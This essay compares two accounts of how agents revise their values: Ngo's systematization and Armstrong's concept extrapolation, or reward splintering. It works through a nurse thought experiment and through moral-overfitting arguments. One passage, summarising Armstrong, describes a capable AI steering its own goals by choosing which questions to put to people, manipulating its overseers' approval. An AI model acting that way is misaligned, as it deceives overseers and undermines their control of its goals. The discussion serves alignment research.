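De Blanc proposed translating the goal instead. Suppose an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's translation would assign each place in the new corridor a probability of corresponding to each place in the old one. The agent could then value a new place by averaging the values of the old places, weighted by those probabilities.

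De Blanc looked for a translation that made the two models as nearly interchangeable as possible. The procedure starts from a place in the new corridor, translates it into the old one, uses the old model to predict what a step would do, and translates the result back to compare it with the new model's direct prediction. It does the same in the opposite direction, and also checks that matching places would look alike to the agent. De Blanc added up the mismatches using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and had a program search for the translation with the smallest total.

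The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one. The new middle place corresponded to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The right-hand end therefore got a value of 1 and every other place got 0, which was the desired result.

De Blanc says someone might, at a stretch, expect the agent to stop one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it thought. This is a small case of splintering. In the old corridor, the right-hand end was also the fourth place from the left, but in the new one it isn't. Under De Blanc's method, the agent goes to the end, which it can see, rather than to the fourth place, which looks like any other place in the middle. The method doesn't depend on why the designer wanted the agent at the end of the old corridor. If the designer had wanted it to stand under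 a lamp in the fourth place, the method would have sent it to the wrong spot.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and said he meant it as a first step. He also thought researchers should find out how people reinterpret their values during their own ontological crises.

### Armstrong's formal version

Armstrong's formal version, from 2020, covers many more kinds of model. *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model as a set of features, F, a set of environments, E, and a probability distribution, Q. Features are things that may be true of the world or take some value in it, such as the temperature in room 3 at 12:01. Environments are the combinations of features that the model covers. Q gives the probability of some features given others.

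The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. These four quantities are the features, and the environments are the ordinary conditions under which the law works. Q reflects the law, which lets us calculate any one of the quantities from the other three.

Now suppose the agent learns to describe gases as atoms bouncing around. One situation in the old model, say a litre of gas at a certain temperature and pressure, corresponds to an enormous number of possible arrangements of atoms. To compare the two models, the agent needs to map each arrangement to the matching situation in the old model. It can then take all the arrangements that match a given volume, temperature and quantity of gas, and use the new model to predict the pressure.

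If the answer always agrees with the ideal gas law, the change is a pure refinement. The agent has learned more detail, and its old law turns out to be a statistical summary of what the atoms do. Armstrong says this can happen if all the atoms are of one type. If there are several types, the new model may predict different pressures for gases that the old model treated as the same, in which case the agent has also found an error in its old beliefs. The van der Waals equations correct the ideal gas law by allowing for differences between gases.

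In *"Generalised" models*, the slides for a talk, Armstrong gives an exact condition for a good match between two models. No set of situations in either model may be more probable than the set of corresponding situations in the other. When one model is simply a more detailed version of the other, each set in the less detailed model must therefore have the same probability as its corresponding set. He suggests that most changes of model are refinements followed by improvements, in which the agent first draws finer distinctions and then corrects its probabilities.

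Reward functions represent values by assigning a score to each environment. When the agent's model changes, the agent needs a new reward function that gives the same score as the old one wherever a new situation corresponds to an old one. *Technical model refinement formalism* calls this new function a refactoring. The reward splinters if there is no natural refactoring or more than one.

Refining a model doesn't make a value ambiguous if every new situation corresponds to an old one, because the old scores determine the new ones. Ambiguity arises in situations with no counterpart in the old model. For the nurse, "give to people in need who ask" and "give to people in need who are standing here" agree about every beggar she has met but disagree about the woman asking by phone. Finding an error in the old model need not make a value ambiguous. Someone can still want a warm room after she gives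 up the ideal gas law.

The definition requires a natural refactoring to have some property of naturalness or simplicity, but leaves that property unspecified. This matters because a rule of giving to everyone who asks, except foreigners who phone on a Tuesday, also agrees with all the nurse's past gifts, and the definition excludes it only because it's unnatural. In the interview, Armstrong says that the formalism may be too general, and that one can easily build toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. The formalism mainly reassured him that he could express any change of ontology in a single framework. He expected to learn from experiments how well extrapolation works.

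### One successor or several

Sometimes there is only one reasonable way to extend a concept. Einstein's theory of relativity changed the meaning of energy, but the new concept clearly continues the old one, and Armstrong doesn't think physicists had several serious options. Temperature, by contrast, has at least two modern successors, both descended from remarks like "it feels hot today". In physics, temperature is the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, a measure of disorder. The other successor belongs to the study of how heat feels. The two can conflict, as when a patient with a fever shivers and asks for another blanket. A nurse whose rule is to keep her patients warm then has to decide whether to go by the thermometer or the shivering.

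Armstrong explains that a concept is easy to extend when it was an approximation to something exact all along. Physics has been lucky because its underlying laws turned out to be surprisingly simple. Even so, the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successors in modern physics, although the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will fall still holds. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, answered that he has no trouble recognizing air or water in daily life, and Armstrong asked whether he would be as confident about air on another planet. Armstrong also suspects that physics makes extrapolation look neater than it is, because the alternatives that physicists discarded are easy to overlook.

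Since he sees no true essence beneath human values, one should expect them to have several successors more often. His example is legal equality. People have strong feelings about fairness, but these depend on the situation, and a storyteller can make almost any behavior seem fair or unfair through presentation. The idea that everyone should be equal before the law came from these feelings, but it is fairly brief and leaves many of them out. He says that if people started again from the same feelings, they might arrive at something quite different.

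This example of extending a concept is surprising because it looks a lot like what Ngo calls systematization. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a similar case, which it calls "reconvergence". An AI works as both a police officer and a social worker, with rewards for enforcing the law and for making people happy. It has never had to do both at once, so it doesn't know what to do when the two conflict. Then it forms the concept of human approval and notices that its programmers approve of both. It can treat law enforcement and happiness as special cases of what they approve of, and infer a more general reward that covers the conflict. So a method meant to preserve the old values can also produce a simpler and broader one.

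### Choosing between the candidates

An agent with several candidates could choose the simplest. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives a candidate less weight the further it departs from the rewards the AI received in training and the more complicated it is. Simplicity helps exclude the nurse's Tuesday rule, but it can also mislead. Franklin and colleagues imagine a program learning to tell wolves from foxes when all the wolves are on snow and all the foxes are on grass. The simplest way to separate them is by background color, so the program would mistake a wolf on grass for a fox. Agents playing the video game CoinRun made a similar mistake when they learned to run to the right rather than to fetch the coin. Armstrong uses simplicity but says he is "not counting on complexity costs to be the things that save us".

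The agent could also hedge between the candidates. To see when it needs to, it can compare the score each candidate could reach if pursued alone with the score they reach when one plan has to serve them all. Suppose an AI has ten hours and gives equal weight to smiles and captions. In training, smiles and captions came together, so an hour's work scored a point on each. Ten hours would score ten on either goal alone, and ten on their average. If the AI later has to spend each hour on one goal or the other, either goal alone could still score ten, but their average can reach only five. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats a large gap of this kind as the sign of serious splintering.

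Adding the two scores gives the AI no reason to prefer an even split, since nine hours on smiles and one on captions also total ten. Armstrong suggests adding their logarithms instead, which builds in diminishing returns. Five hours on each then beats nine and one, and leaving either goal with nothing is the worst possible result. He thinks people do something similar. Few could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but almost any answer would leave a world with both people and art in it.

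Hedging between candidate values works badly when they are opposites. An agent that wants both paperclips and human flourishing can get plenty of each, but Armstrong admits that there is no good compromise with a value that favors extreme suffering. Filan pressed him on a stranger case, in which someone wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. This value fits everything she has done so far, but after that point it is the exact opposite of the ordinary extension.

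Armstrong replied that for every odd candidate that reverses the value there is another that, say, doubles it, and that these tend to cancel out. Strictly, the second would have to triple the value to cancel a reversal, but this doesn't affect his general point. He also said that human values generally don't reverse for no reason, and that people would say they don't want theirs to. He compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, the question of why the past should be any guide to the future. That seems fair, but it means the agent needs to start with sensible expectations about how values behave, because the training examples alone won't supply them. Armstrong called the conservative mixture a placeholder rather than a complete method.

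The most obvious way for an agent to learn how a value applies to a new situation is to ask people. Armstrong says many people think his approach relies on this, but he considers it a stopgap for AIs much less capable than people. According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, a capable AI may be able to predict the answer to each question it could ask. If different questions lead to different answers, it can choose its own goal by choosing the question, and get people to approve that goal. Developers could show the AI examples of manipulative and honest questions, but eventually it may be able to get whatever answer it likes using only questions that count as honest. At that point people have nothing left to teach it, and it has to extend its values by its own judgment, perhaps with some extra caution that the developers have built in.

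### A skill, not a forecast

As of 2026, Armstrong still proposes concept extrapolation, which he now calls value generalisation, as a skill that a safe AI would need, rather than predicting that AIs will have it. His *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) is a plan for a small research team to develop the skill. He stresses there that knowing what people would think best is different from doing it, so developers have to build the skill into the AI's goals. When a reader of a related post, *Value generalisation 2*, asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals, the answer was "By construction and by design". Developers would test, and to some extent prove, that the AI extends human values at least as well as any human would, and then make those extended values its goals.

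To turn this into an account of what agents do when they reflect, we would first have to show that they want to preserve their old values. An AI could work out exactly what honesty requires in a new situation and not care. We would also need to know which extensions the agent would think of, since it can't choose one that never occurs to it, and what would make it notice a problem. The nurse might send money to the woman on the phone without realizing that her rule had become unclear.

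Even then, the account would make few predictions without a rule for choosing between candidates. Armstrong's slides give the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Within a few years, the communists had lost power and Croatia had left Yugoslavia. Armstrong's account explains why this man would have to work out what he had been loyal to, but it doesn't predict whether he would become a Croatian patriot or stay loyal to a country that no longer existed.

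## How to tell the two accounts apart

Ngo and Armstrong both take an example from relativity. *Value systematization* uses Newtonian mechanics, which became a special case of general relativity, and Ngo thinks one value can replace several in a similar way. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong uses the concept of energy, which relativity changed but left recognizable, and he hopes the same could happen to a value. If one episode in physics can illustrate both processes, they may be the same process.

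The two accounts are easier to tell apart because Ngo and Armstrong have different parts of the shift from Newton to Einstein in mind. Ngo is talking about laws. Newton's laws were once thought to cover everything, and after Einstein they were an approximation that works for slow objects in weak gravity. Armstrong is talking about a concept used in the laws, energy. In Newtonian physics, an object of mass m moving at speed v has energy ½mv². In special relativity, its energy is mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light, and at everyday speeds this is very nearly mc² + ½mv². The mc² term doesn't depend on speed, so an engineer comparing the object's energy at two everyday speeds still gets very nearly the old answer.

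It can also be easier to systematize the laws than to extend the concept of energy. General relativity, which adds gravity, neatly accounts for Newton's laws, but physicists have no agreed way to define the total energy of an expanding universe. Armstrong mentions energy in general relativity as a possible exception to his view that concepts in physics extrapolate easily.

Armstrong's and Ngo's own labels are less helpful for classifying changes in values. Armstrong calls legal equality both a "distillation" of people's feelings about fairness and an extrapolation from them. Ngo includes "what counts as lying?" among the questions that systematizing answers, although it looks like a question about extending a concept. One has to look at what happened to the agent to classify a particular change.

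### Five tests

| What to check | If the agent systematized | If the agent extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| What set off the revision | A conflict between values, or just a wish for something simpler | A situation in which features of a concept came apart |
| Standing of the old value | An example of the new value, or a means to it | Still wanted for its own sake |
| Old verdicts overturned | Anything from a few to a great many | Almost none |
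| Number of terminal values | Fewer | The same, or occasionally more |
| What decides the next new case | The general value | Whatever had mattered in the earlier cases |

The trigger is the least reliable of these. Armstrong puts all cases on a continuum, from recognizing a repainted car as a car to adopting a new picture of physical reality. He accepts that splintering happens constantly, so almost any revision will follow some novelty. Ngo thinks that novel inputs may trigger systematization too. The trigger is most useful when nothing new has happened. If the nurse spends a quiet Sunday thinking about her four values and ends up caring only about welfare, she had nothing to extrapolate, because none of her concepts had broken down.

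An old value's standing is more informative, but it can change in two ways that are easy to confuse. The old value can become a means to the new one or an example of it. For a utilitarian, honesty becomes a means, because an honest conversation usually produces welfare but isn't an example of it. An environmentalist who used to care only about her own beach can go on caring about it as an example of nature, without treating it as a means to anything. One test for honesty is to show the nurse good evidence that it does nothing for her patients and see whether she stays honest. A test for the beach is to offer its defender a trade in which her beach becomes a car park and two better beaches elsewhere get protection. She will probably accept if her beach now matters to her only as a piece of nature.

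Overturned verdicts are strong evidence against extrapolation. Armstrong's formalism preserves the old scores, and he makes a similar point about diamonds in the interview. Whatever "diamond" might come to mean in a strange future, he says, we can go back to the setting in which people first collected diamonds, where their preferences should be clear. A nurse who would now reverse thirty of her last hundred decisions, without having learned any new facts about them, hasn't extrapolated. If she would reverse only one or two, she may have extrapolated or she may be a cautious systematizer.

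The number of terminal values can mislead. Extrapolation can turn one value into two when a concept has two good successors, and an agent can lose a value without generalizing anything. A commenter on Ngo's post imagined a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. He would always lose more money and power by killing than the thrill was worth, so he could delete the value he places on killing to save computation and behave exactly as before.

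The best test is probably what determines a person's decision in a new case. Anyone who knows a systematizer's principle can work out roughly what she will do, but predicting an extrapolator requires knowing her history. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares moral principles to a curve drawn through data points, and describes, with some irony, a third sort of person, who refuses to draw a curve and does whatever seems reasonable in each case. This policy matches all of that person's intuitions perfectly, but he can't use it to decide a case in advance. On the other four tests he would look like an extrapolator.

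### The nurse and the overdose

A nurse who extrapolates can resolve the conflict over the double dose if her promise of silence never covered it. But if the colleague had said of the patient, "I'm telling you because I know you'll never tell her," then any reading would count the remark as a confidence and evading the question as deception. The features that usually go together in each concept still do, so extending either concept won't help.

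Armstrong's hedging might still help the nurse if she applies it to two values she already holds instead of two readings of one value. She could keep all four of her values and tell the patient that someone made a mistake with the dose, without saying who. The patient would learn what happened to her, and the colleague would not be named, though he may well feel betrayed.

If she systematizes, she asks what would do the most good, and she may tell the patient the same thing. Patients who know about an overdose can watch for symptoms, and nurses who expect to be exposed stop admitting mistakes. An observer who saw only this conversation couldn't tell whether she had systematized her values or extrapolated her concepts. The two nurses would act differently if the patient had fully recovered and the truth would only make her afraid of hospitals. The systematizer might then tell her that some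 people just have a bad night.

Perhaps the nurse had a ranking of the two values all along, and the overdose only revealed it. The commenter with the psychopath example made a similar suggestion about rule-followers in general, modeling each rule as a score and assuming that the person picks the action with the larger total. Ngo replied that this doesn't close the gap, because the total depends on weights that the rules don't supply. The total is also very sensitive to those weights, since clashes make up a small share of all cases. The nurse may have had a hundred honest conversations and kept fifty secrets. She would have done all of that whether she gave truth twice as much weight as confidentiality or half as much. Her record fits almost any ratio, so her choice about the overdose probably helps create the ranking.

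### The nurse and the brain-dead man

A week later, the nurse is caring for a man whose brain has died. A ventilator keeps his heart beating until surgeons can take his kidneys. She always tells her patients what she is about to do, as part of being truthful with them. Now she is about to turn him onto his side. Does she owe him an explanation? Until now, all her patients had been both in her care and able to take in what she told them, either right away or after waking. This man is in her care but will never be able to take in what she tells him.

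If she extrapolates, she tries to work out which feature had mattered. She may decide that she explained things for the sake of someone who could understand. In that case he is no longer a patient as far as truthfulness goes, though he may still be one for washing and keeping covered. Her concept of a patient then has two successors, as temperature did. If she can't decide, she can hedge by telling him anyway, since it takes only one sentence. She overturns none of her old verdicts and values truthfulness as much as before.

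If she has already systematized her values, the answer seems to come faster. Nothing can go well or badly for the man any more, so she thinks about his daughter, who is sitting by the bed, and about the people waiting for the kidneys. She talks to him if that comforts his daughter.

But to get there she had to decide that someone without a working brain has no welfare, and that ignoring a dead man's wishes does him no harm. Philosophers dispute the second claim. So she has extrapolated after all, by extending the concept of welfare. Armstrong observes that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between human and non-human is fairly clear, and that some of the biggest fights are over embryos and fetuses, where the line is unclear. A principle about welfare has unclear borders too. Because the nurse reduced four values to one, everything she cares about now depends on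 where she draws those borders.

### The gear that moves the piston

The longest argument in the comments on *Value systematization* is about whether an agent would ever simplify a value without a new discovery that forced the change. The commenter who had imagined an agent that loves Alice and Bob proposed a clearer example. Someone studies a huge machine, works out how each gear moves, and later understands what one gear is for. Her description of that gear was already correct, so the commenter asked why, if she had wanted it to turn once a minute, she would now want anything different.

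Ngo suggested three reasons. She might change her mind about what makes it the same gear as it wears down. She might learn about relativity and find that "spinning" and "minute" depend on the observer. Or she might realize that she had been identifying the gear as the one that drives the piston, when a different gear drives it. He admitted these were a little contrived, but thought a value about a single gear was too.

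The commenter replied that the first two are changes in the agent's picture of the world, which he wanted to keep separate. He considered the third an ordinary mistake. If you mean to send money to a friend and discover that you have the wrong account number, you correct the number, and your feelings about your friend don't change.

Ngo then removed the mistake from the example. The agent used to care about one particular gear, which does drive the piston. It now cares about whichever gear drives the piston, so a replacement would be fine. Seeing the whole machine showed the agent a new property of the gear, its function. For the self-repairing gear, the function is also the simpler thing to care about.

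The commenter answers that the agent has only found out what it cared about. This assumes that an agent can't inspect its values directly and has to guess at them. On this view, the agent's best guess was "I care about this gear" until someone mentioned a replacement, and then it became "I care about whatever drives the piston", though nothing about the machine had changed.

Most of the five tests count against Ngo's account here. The agent has one terminal value before the change and one after. It overturns no old verdict, because the two descriptions had always picked out the same gear. The old value doesn't become an example of the new one or a means to it, since the old gear is scrap after a swap. No new fact set off the change, which fits Ngo's account, but that is the weakest test. Armstrong would call this splintering, because two features, being this lump of metal and driving the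 piston, had always gone together until someone imagined a case where they didn't.

The commenter's version also resembles Armstrong's view in his AXRP interview. He contrasts extrapolation with methods that replace an agent's goals. He wants the agent to extend its values in a way that could look, in retrospect, as if it had been learning about a fixed set of values all along. So a good extrapolation should look like a discovery afterwards, whether or not the values were fixed beforehand.

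Developers can test this in an AI by saving a copy of the system from before the question about the swap came up. They can then swap the gear without prompting the copy to think about it, and see which gear it looks after. If the copy tends the old gear, reflection changed the value. If it tends the replacement, reflection probably only uncovered the value. If it hesitates or behaves differently across runs, the question about the swap partly determined what the system valued.

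### Writing in an exception

The commenter who compared rules to a chess expert's skills proposed a way to settle conflicts between rules without a principle. The agent decides by intuition, and the decision then becomes part of the rules. He pictured each rule as a region in a space of possible situations. When one rule overrides another, the border between their regions moves, so the rules themselves change a little each time.

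He quoted the chess player Josh Waitzkin on how such skill develops. A beginner learns how much each piece is worth, and later that a rook works better with a bishop than with a knight, but a queen tends to work better with a knight. Eventually the player learns a layer of principles that are exceptions to the earlier ones and applies them without thinking. Perhaps a nurse with thirty years on the wards knows when to keep a secret in much the same way.

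Someone objected that chess does have a correct systematization, "win the game", and that the exceptions only serve it. The proposer replied that people learn in the same way in both cases, by adjusting to the feeling that one choice was better than another, whether that feeling comes from losing a game or from regret. This is a plausible description of how people learn, but it leaves out a difference in how mistakes get corrected. A chess player with a bad exception will lose games because of it, whereas a nurse has mainly her own regret to go by, and each earlier exception has altered what she regrets.

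By these tests, making exceptions looks very much like extrapolation applied to conflicts between values. Both values keep their standing, and their number stays the same. The agent overturns no earlier verdicts and decides each new case by its resemblance to earlier ones. But the rules get longer. The pressure towards simplicity that Ngo describes should therefore be strongest in an agent that has settled many conflicts this way, which would make exceptions a common stage before systematization.

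Exceptions can also conflict with an agent's views about which differences matter. Ngo mentions people who think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley away from a larger group and towards one person, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it. They could add an exception for killing by hand, but they also say that it makes no moral difference whether you do something by hand or with a lever, so they have to look for a better distinction.

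Ngo says that one could call this search moral philosophy, and that doing a lot of moral philosophy is basically the same as doing a lot of systematizing. But it seems possible to do moral philosophy without systematizing. Someone might conclude that pushing is worse because it uses a person's body as a tool, whereas diverting the trolley would save the same people even if nobody were on the side track. She has done some moral philosophy, but she still has separate rules about killing and saving lives, with a clearer boundary between them.

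### Where the accounts compete

The gear commenter complained that Ngo had treated three different things as one: restating a value at another level of description, settling a conflict between values, and repairing a value after one's understanding of the world has changed. Armstrong's account is mainly about the third. Ngo's works best for conflicts between values, which extending concepts often can't settle. To that extent the two accounts address different problems, and an agent could need both.

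The two processes could also alternate. When the nurse extends "a beggar I meet" to a flood victim on the phone, and "a sick friend" to a sick neighbour she hardly knows, the two values begin to cover the same people. She can then easily merge them into a single concern for anyone in trouble. After that, she has to work out what counts as trouble, so she starts extending a concept again. People's moral circle may have widened partly in this way.

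The two accounts mainly disagree about what an agent does when it meets a case its values don't cover and wants an answer. In the gear exchange, Ngo claims that agents who value simplicity will systematize, and that agents with an incomplete picture of the world, which is all of them, will systematize if they want well-defined preferences across a wide range of situations. The second claim fails unless the agent also wants simplicity. Without that, it can get a well-defined preference about the flood victim by deciding what "beggar" had meant, or about the overdose by writing in an exception, and keep the values it has. The gear commenter doubts that most agents want simplicity strongly enough to replace their values.

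So the difference between the accounts would show in how an agent behaves after it has an answer. One sign is whether the answer carries over to an unrelated conflict. Suppose the nurse, some time after the overdose, has to choose between visiting a friend in hospital and working an extra shift to send money to the flood victim. If she decided what to do about the overdose by asking what would do the most good, she can decide this the same way. If she changed what counts as a confidence, or added an exception, that doesn't help her here.

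It would also help to find a case in which acting on the old value does harm and has no further benefit. A patient who will die before evening asks her nurse whether her dog is all right, and the dog has died. A nurse who still values truthfulness for its own sake has a reason not to say yes, even if she decides that kindness matters more, while a nurse who has come to value honesty only as a means to welfare has almost no reason not to.

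## Whether values can be compressed the way theories compress observations

Scientists like short theories partly because a short theory that fits many observations tends to predict new ones. If something similar is true of values, a nurse who replaces four values with one could be correcting mistakes as well as simplifying. Some philosophers think moral reasoning works a bit like this. They treat verdicts about particular cases as data and principles as theories, and look for fairly simple principles that agree with most of the verdicts.

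Carlsmith's image of a curve through data points comes from statistics. Suppose ten points lie close to a straight line. You can draw the line and treat the small gaps as measurement error, or you can draw a winding curve that passes through every point. The curve fits the ten points better, but if the gaps are errors, it will probably predict an eleventh point less well, because its bends reproduce those errors. Statisticians call this overfitting. Underfitting is the opposite mistake, such as drawing a straight line through points that really follow an arch and dismissing the arch as error.

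A nurse would overfit if she made a harsh judgment at the end of a double shift and turned it into a rule. If she instead adopted the rule "never cause anyone pain" and concluded that she had been wrong to approve of injections, she would underfit.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the comparison in more detail in *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002). Someone fitting principles to cases also needs a view about errors, such as how often intuitions go wrong and whether similar ones go wrong together, and a prior, meaning how plausible each set of principles seemed before looking at the cases. The best set has the highest product of its prior and the probability that people would have the intuitions they do if it were correct.

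Hanson allows the "curve" to be either a general principle or a set of verdicts about a few typical cases plus some way of judging the cases in between. The second option sounds much more like a nurse who extrapolates than one who systematizes, so accepting the analogy doesn't commit anyone to having few principles.

### The nurse's twenty judgments

Suppose the nurse has 20 firm judgments about cases on her ward and is considering three ways to account for them. The figures are invented.

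| What she adopts | Length in words | Judgments it overturns | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty rules, one for each judgment | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Three principles | 90 | 2 | 90 + 2c |
| One principle about welfare | 20 | 6 | 20 + 6c |

Each of the twenty rules has ten words, like "Tell a patient the dose if she asks about it." The welfare principle might be "Do whatever makes the people your choice affects best off overall, counting each of them equally and counting nothing else." An option's score is its length in words plus c for each judgment it overturns, and a lower score is better. So c is the number of extra words the agent would accept to keep one judgment.

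Moving from one principle to three adds 70 words and saves four judgments, or 17.5 words per judgment. Moving from three principles to twenty rules adds another 110 words and saves two judgments, or 55 words per judgment. The welfare principle therefore has the lowest total when c is below 17.5, the three principles when c is between 17.5 and 55, and the twenty rules when c is above 55.

She can't work out c from the 20 judgments. Two nurses could agree about every case and make no arithmetic mistakes, yet one could end up with a single principle and the other with twenty rules. *Against being fanatical*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes moral theory as this kind of trade-off between simplicity and fit. It argues that simplicity can't have infinite weight, because almost nobody accepts a theory that has only one or two axioms but fits far fewer cases. The post deliberately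 leaves open how much weight simplicity should have.

Using the same c for every judgment is also unrealistic. The post imagines a theory that matches all our intuitions except that it allows people to torture babies for fun. This theory fits more cases than most moral theories do, but clearly we should reject it. The nurse may likewise care much more about some of the six judgments than others. If one is that surgeons may not kill a healthy man to give his organs to five patients, losing it matters more than losing her view about visiting hours.

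Word count is also a crude measure of simplicity. "Live virtuously" is only two words, and it overturns none of her judgments if "virtuously" covers everything she approves of. Justice Everywhere's *An ad-hominem attack on an ad-hominem attack on non-consequentialism* uses "live virtuously" to make a similar point about "maximise", which leaves open whose interests count and how to measure them. A fair comparison would also have to include the complexity of the concepts.

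### How often she thinks she is wrong

Hanson offers a way to estimate c. The more error someone expects in her intuitions, the more she should prefer simple principles, because large errors make it hard to tell which patterns in the data are real.

To put this in figures, suppose the nurse begins by thinking that each extra word makes a set of principles 10% less likely to be right. Suppose also that each of her judgments has the same probability ε of being a mistake, whatever the others are. Then the most probable option is the one with the lowest total cost, where

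c = ln((1 − ε)/ε) / ln(1/0.9).

| Chance that a judgment is mistaken | c | Most probable option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | about 13 | One principle |
| 1 in 10 | about 21 | Three principles |
| 1 in 100 | about 44 | Three principles |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 66 | Twenty rules |

This result depends heavily on the penalty of 10% a word. If she thinks each extra word makes the principles only 1% less likely to be right, she should keep all twenty rules even if one judgment in five is mistaken.

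Hanson is more suspicious of intuitions that arose through historical accident or that secretly favour oneself or one's own group. One of his examples is the belief that slaveholders should protect slaves from a freedom they couldn't manage. He argues that our intuitions about health care show both signs. On his theory, people evolved to look after the sick partly to show loyalty to their allies, and they visit friends in hospital today for similar reasons. So he suggests that we look for principles that fit our judgments in other areas of life and apply them to health care. He says that distrusting our intuitions more "might, but need not" lead us as far as utilitarianism.

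His theory is speculative, and he acknowledges that there is no widely accepted account of how human health behaviour evolved. But if he is right, the nurse should have some doubts about her sense that she must visit sick friends. It also matters whether her mistakes have a common source. If all six judgments that the welfare principle overturns favour her friends, one good reason to distrust her loyalty could undermine all of them. If all six are about lying, and she has no reason to think she is biased about lying, the pattern suggests that the principle has left something out.

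There might also be a reason to expect the moral truth to be simple. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao compares a view on which there are many separate duties with a view on which a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong. Suppose we want to explain ten moral facts, such as that injuring people is wrong and that breaking promises is wrong. If the duties are separate, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of wrong and permissible acts. If one feature explains them all and there are, say, 20 candidate features, there are only 20 possible combinations. If we treat the combinations on each view as equally likely, the actual one is about 51 times as likely on the single-feature view. We should then prefer that view unless we initially found it more than 51 times less plausible than the other.

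A pluralist can reject the assumption that all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. W. D. Ross, whom Zhao discusses, thought it self-evident that we have several kinds of duties. Someone who agrees with him would expect roughly the combination we have, without assuming that a single feature explains it.

Zhao's argument also works only if there are moral truths. If there aren't any, he argues, we have no clear way to decide how much fit to give up for simplicity. Hanson makes the same assumption when he treats the best-fitting principles as an estimate of moral truth. It's less clear that an agent's values are estimates of anything. The nurse could be wrong about whether she ought to visit her friend, or about why she goes, but it's hard to see what she would be getting wrong just by wanting to go.

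### Powers and Portmore

Powers (2024) argues in *Moral Overfitting* that ethicists often fit their theories too closely to cases. Powers defines a moral model as one that takes a description of a situation and predicts what is right or wrong in it. When a prediction seems wrong, ethicists usually revise the model and rarely ask whether they are overfitting. Williamson (2023) notes in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* that few philosophers of science still accept the crude idea that a single counterexample refutes a theory.

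Powers uses Immanuel Kant's views on marriage as an example of overfitting. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and this principle applies equally to men and women. He also accepted that husbands were superior to their wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant got there, but describes a model that would combine the two views by adding a clause about husbands to the general principle. The model would match what Kant's neighbours thought about marriage, but it would also imply that unequal incomes and inequality in public life are acceptable.

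The example depends partly on our already knowing that the clause is wrong. To Kant's neighbours, it would have looked like a short addition that let them keep a great many firm judgments. By the nurse's formula, they would have had good reason to keep it unless c was tiny. A preference for simplicity doesn't help much against a consistent mistake, because such a mistake is easy to state briefly. Hanson's advice to look for bias towards one's own group would probably have helped more, at least with the men.

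Powers uses simplicity only to break ties, and would rather restrict the cases that ethicists use than give it much weight. On this view, we should be most willing to revise a model for cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. For example, diverting a trolley and pushing a man in front of it both fit a rule about harming one person to save many. In a more elaborate case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a tractor is also heading towards the five people in the trolley's path, and it will stop only if the diverted trolley hits someone. Powers suggests that we might reasonably leave this case out when building a model, although an exceptionless moral law would have to cover it.

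This seems sensible, but Powers doesn't explain how to tell when a rule for generating cases is too complicated. Leaving out a case has the same effect as setting its c to zero, so ethicists would still have to decide how much their judgments matter. The nurse can refuse to let a strange case change her principles, but she still has to act if it turns up on her ward.

In *Moral Theory* (2023), Douglas Portmore goes further and denies that simplicity is a virtue in its own right. He recognizes only four explanatory virtues (modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power) and warns against both overfitting and underfitting. On this view, the trouble with the nurse's twenty rules is presumably that they don't connect her judgments to one another or help her with a twenty-first case. If a longer set of principles did both as well as a shorter one, its length wouldn't count against it.

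Portmore also thinks we are justified in believing that things are as they seem until we have grounds for doubt. A conflict with a well-supported principle might give the nurse such grounds, but the principle's brevity wouldn't. So if agents who revise their values share Portmore's concerns, they may be satisfied with a long list of values that fit together well, and have no reason to keep shortening it.

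### Getting more evidence

Scientists can often avoid arguing about how much simplicity matters by collecting more data. Suppose the nurse had 2,000 judgments, and the three principles still overturned a tenth of them while the welfare principle still overturned three-tenths. The totals would be 90 + 200c for the three principles, 20 + 600c for the welfare principle, and 20,000 for a separate rule for each judgment. The three principles would have the lowest total for any c between 0.175 and about 99.5, so nurses who valued simplicity very differently would still choose them.

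She could get 2,000 judgments by making up cases, as philosophers do, but hundreds of variations on the overdose story would give her much less information than hundreds of unrelated cases. If she adds a clause for each case, she will also overfit more as the number of cases grows, which seems to be what worries Powers about the trolley literature.

Her judgments can also change because she has accepted a principle, whereas planets don't move differently when astronomers accept a new theory. Suppose c is 30, so the total is 150 for the three principles and 200 for the welfare principle. She adopts the welfare principle anyway, because a friend talks her into it. A year later, five of the six judgments that conflicted with it have changed to fit it. Its total is now only 50, and it seems to be an excellent summary of what she thinks, although she hasn't learned anything new about the cases.

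Makin (2012) criticizes a related practice among moral philosophers, who support a principle by showing that it matches our intuitions and then use it to overturn intuitions that don't match. Scientists who trust a theory also reject odd readings, but they can usually check the instrument separately, while the nurse can't easily check her own judgment that way.

Statisticians often test for overfitting by setting aside some data until they have finished building a model. Powers doubts that ethicists can do this, because it's unclear which judgments they should hold back and whether they have enough good ones to spare. A moral model's predictions are also harder to check than a weather forecast, because anyone can see whether the sky is clear, but we don't have a comparable way to find out whether someone should divert a trolley.

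Something like this test seems possible for a single person's values. Before she adopts the principle, the nurse could write down her verdicts on ten new cases and put them in an envelope. If she opened it a year after adopting the principle, she would know how well the principle predicts her earlier verdicts. But if it predicted them badly, she would still have to decide whether to return to her old view or be glad she had left it behind.

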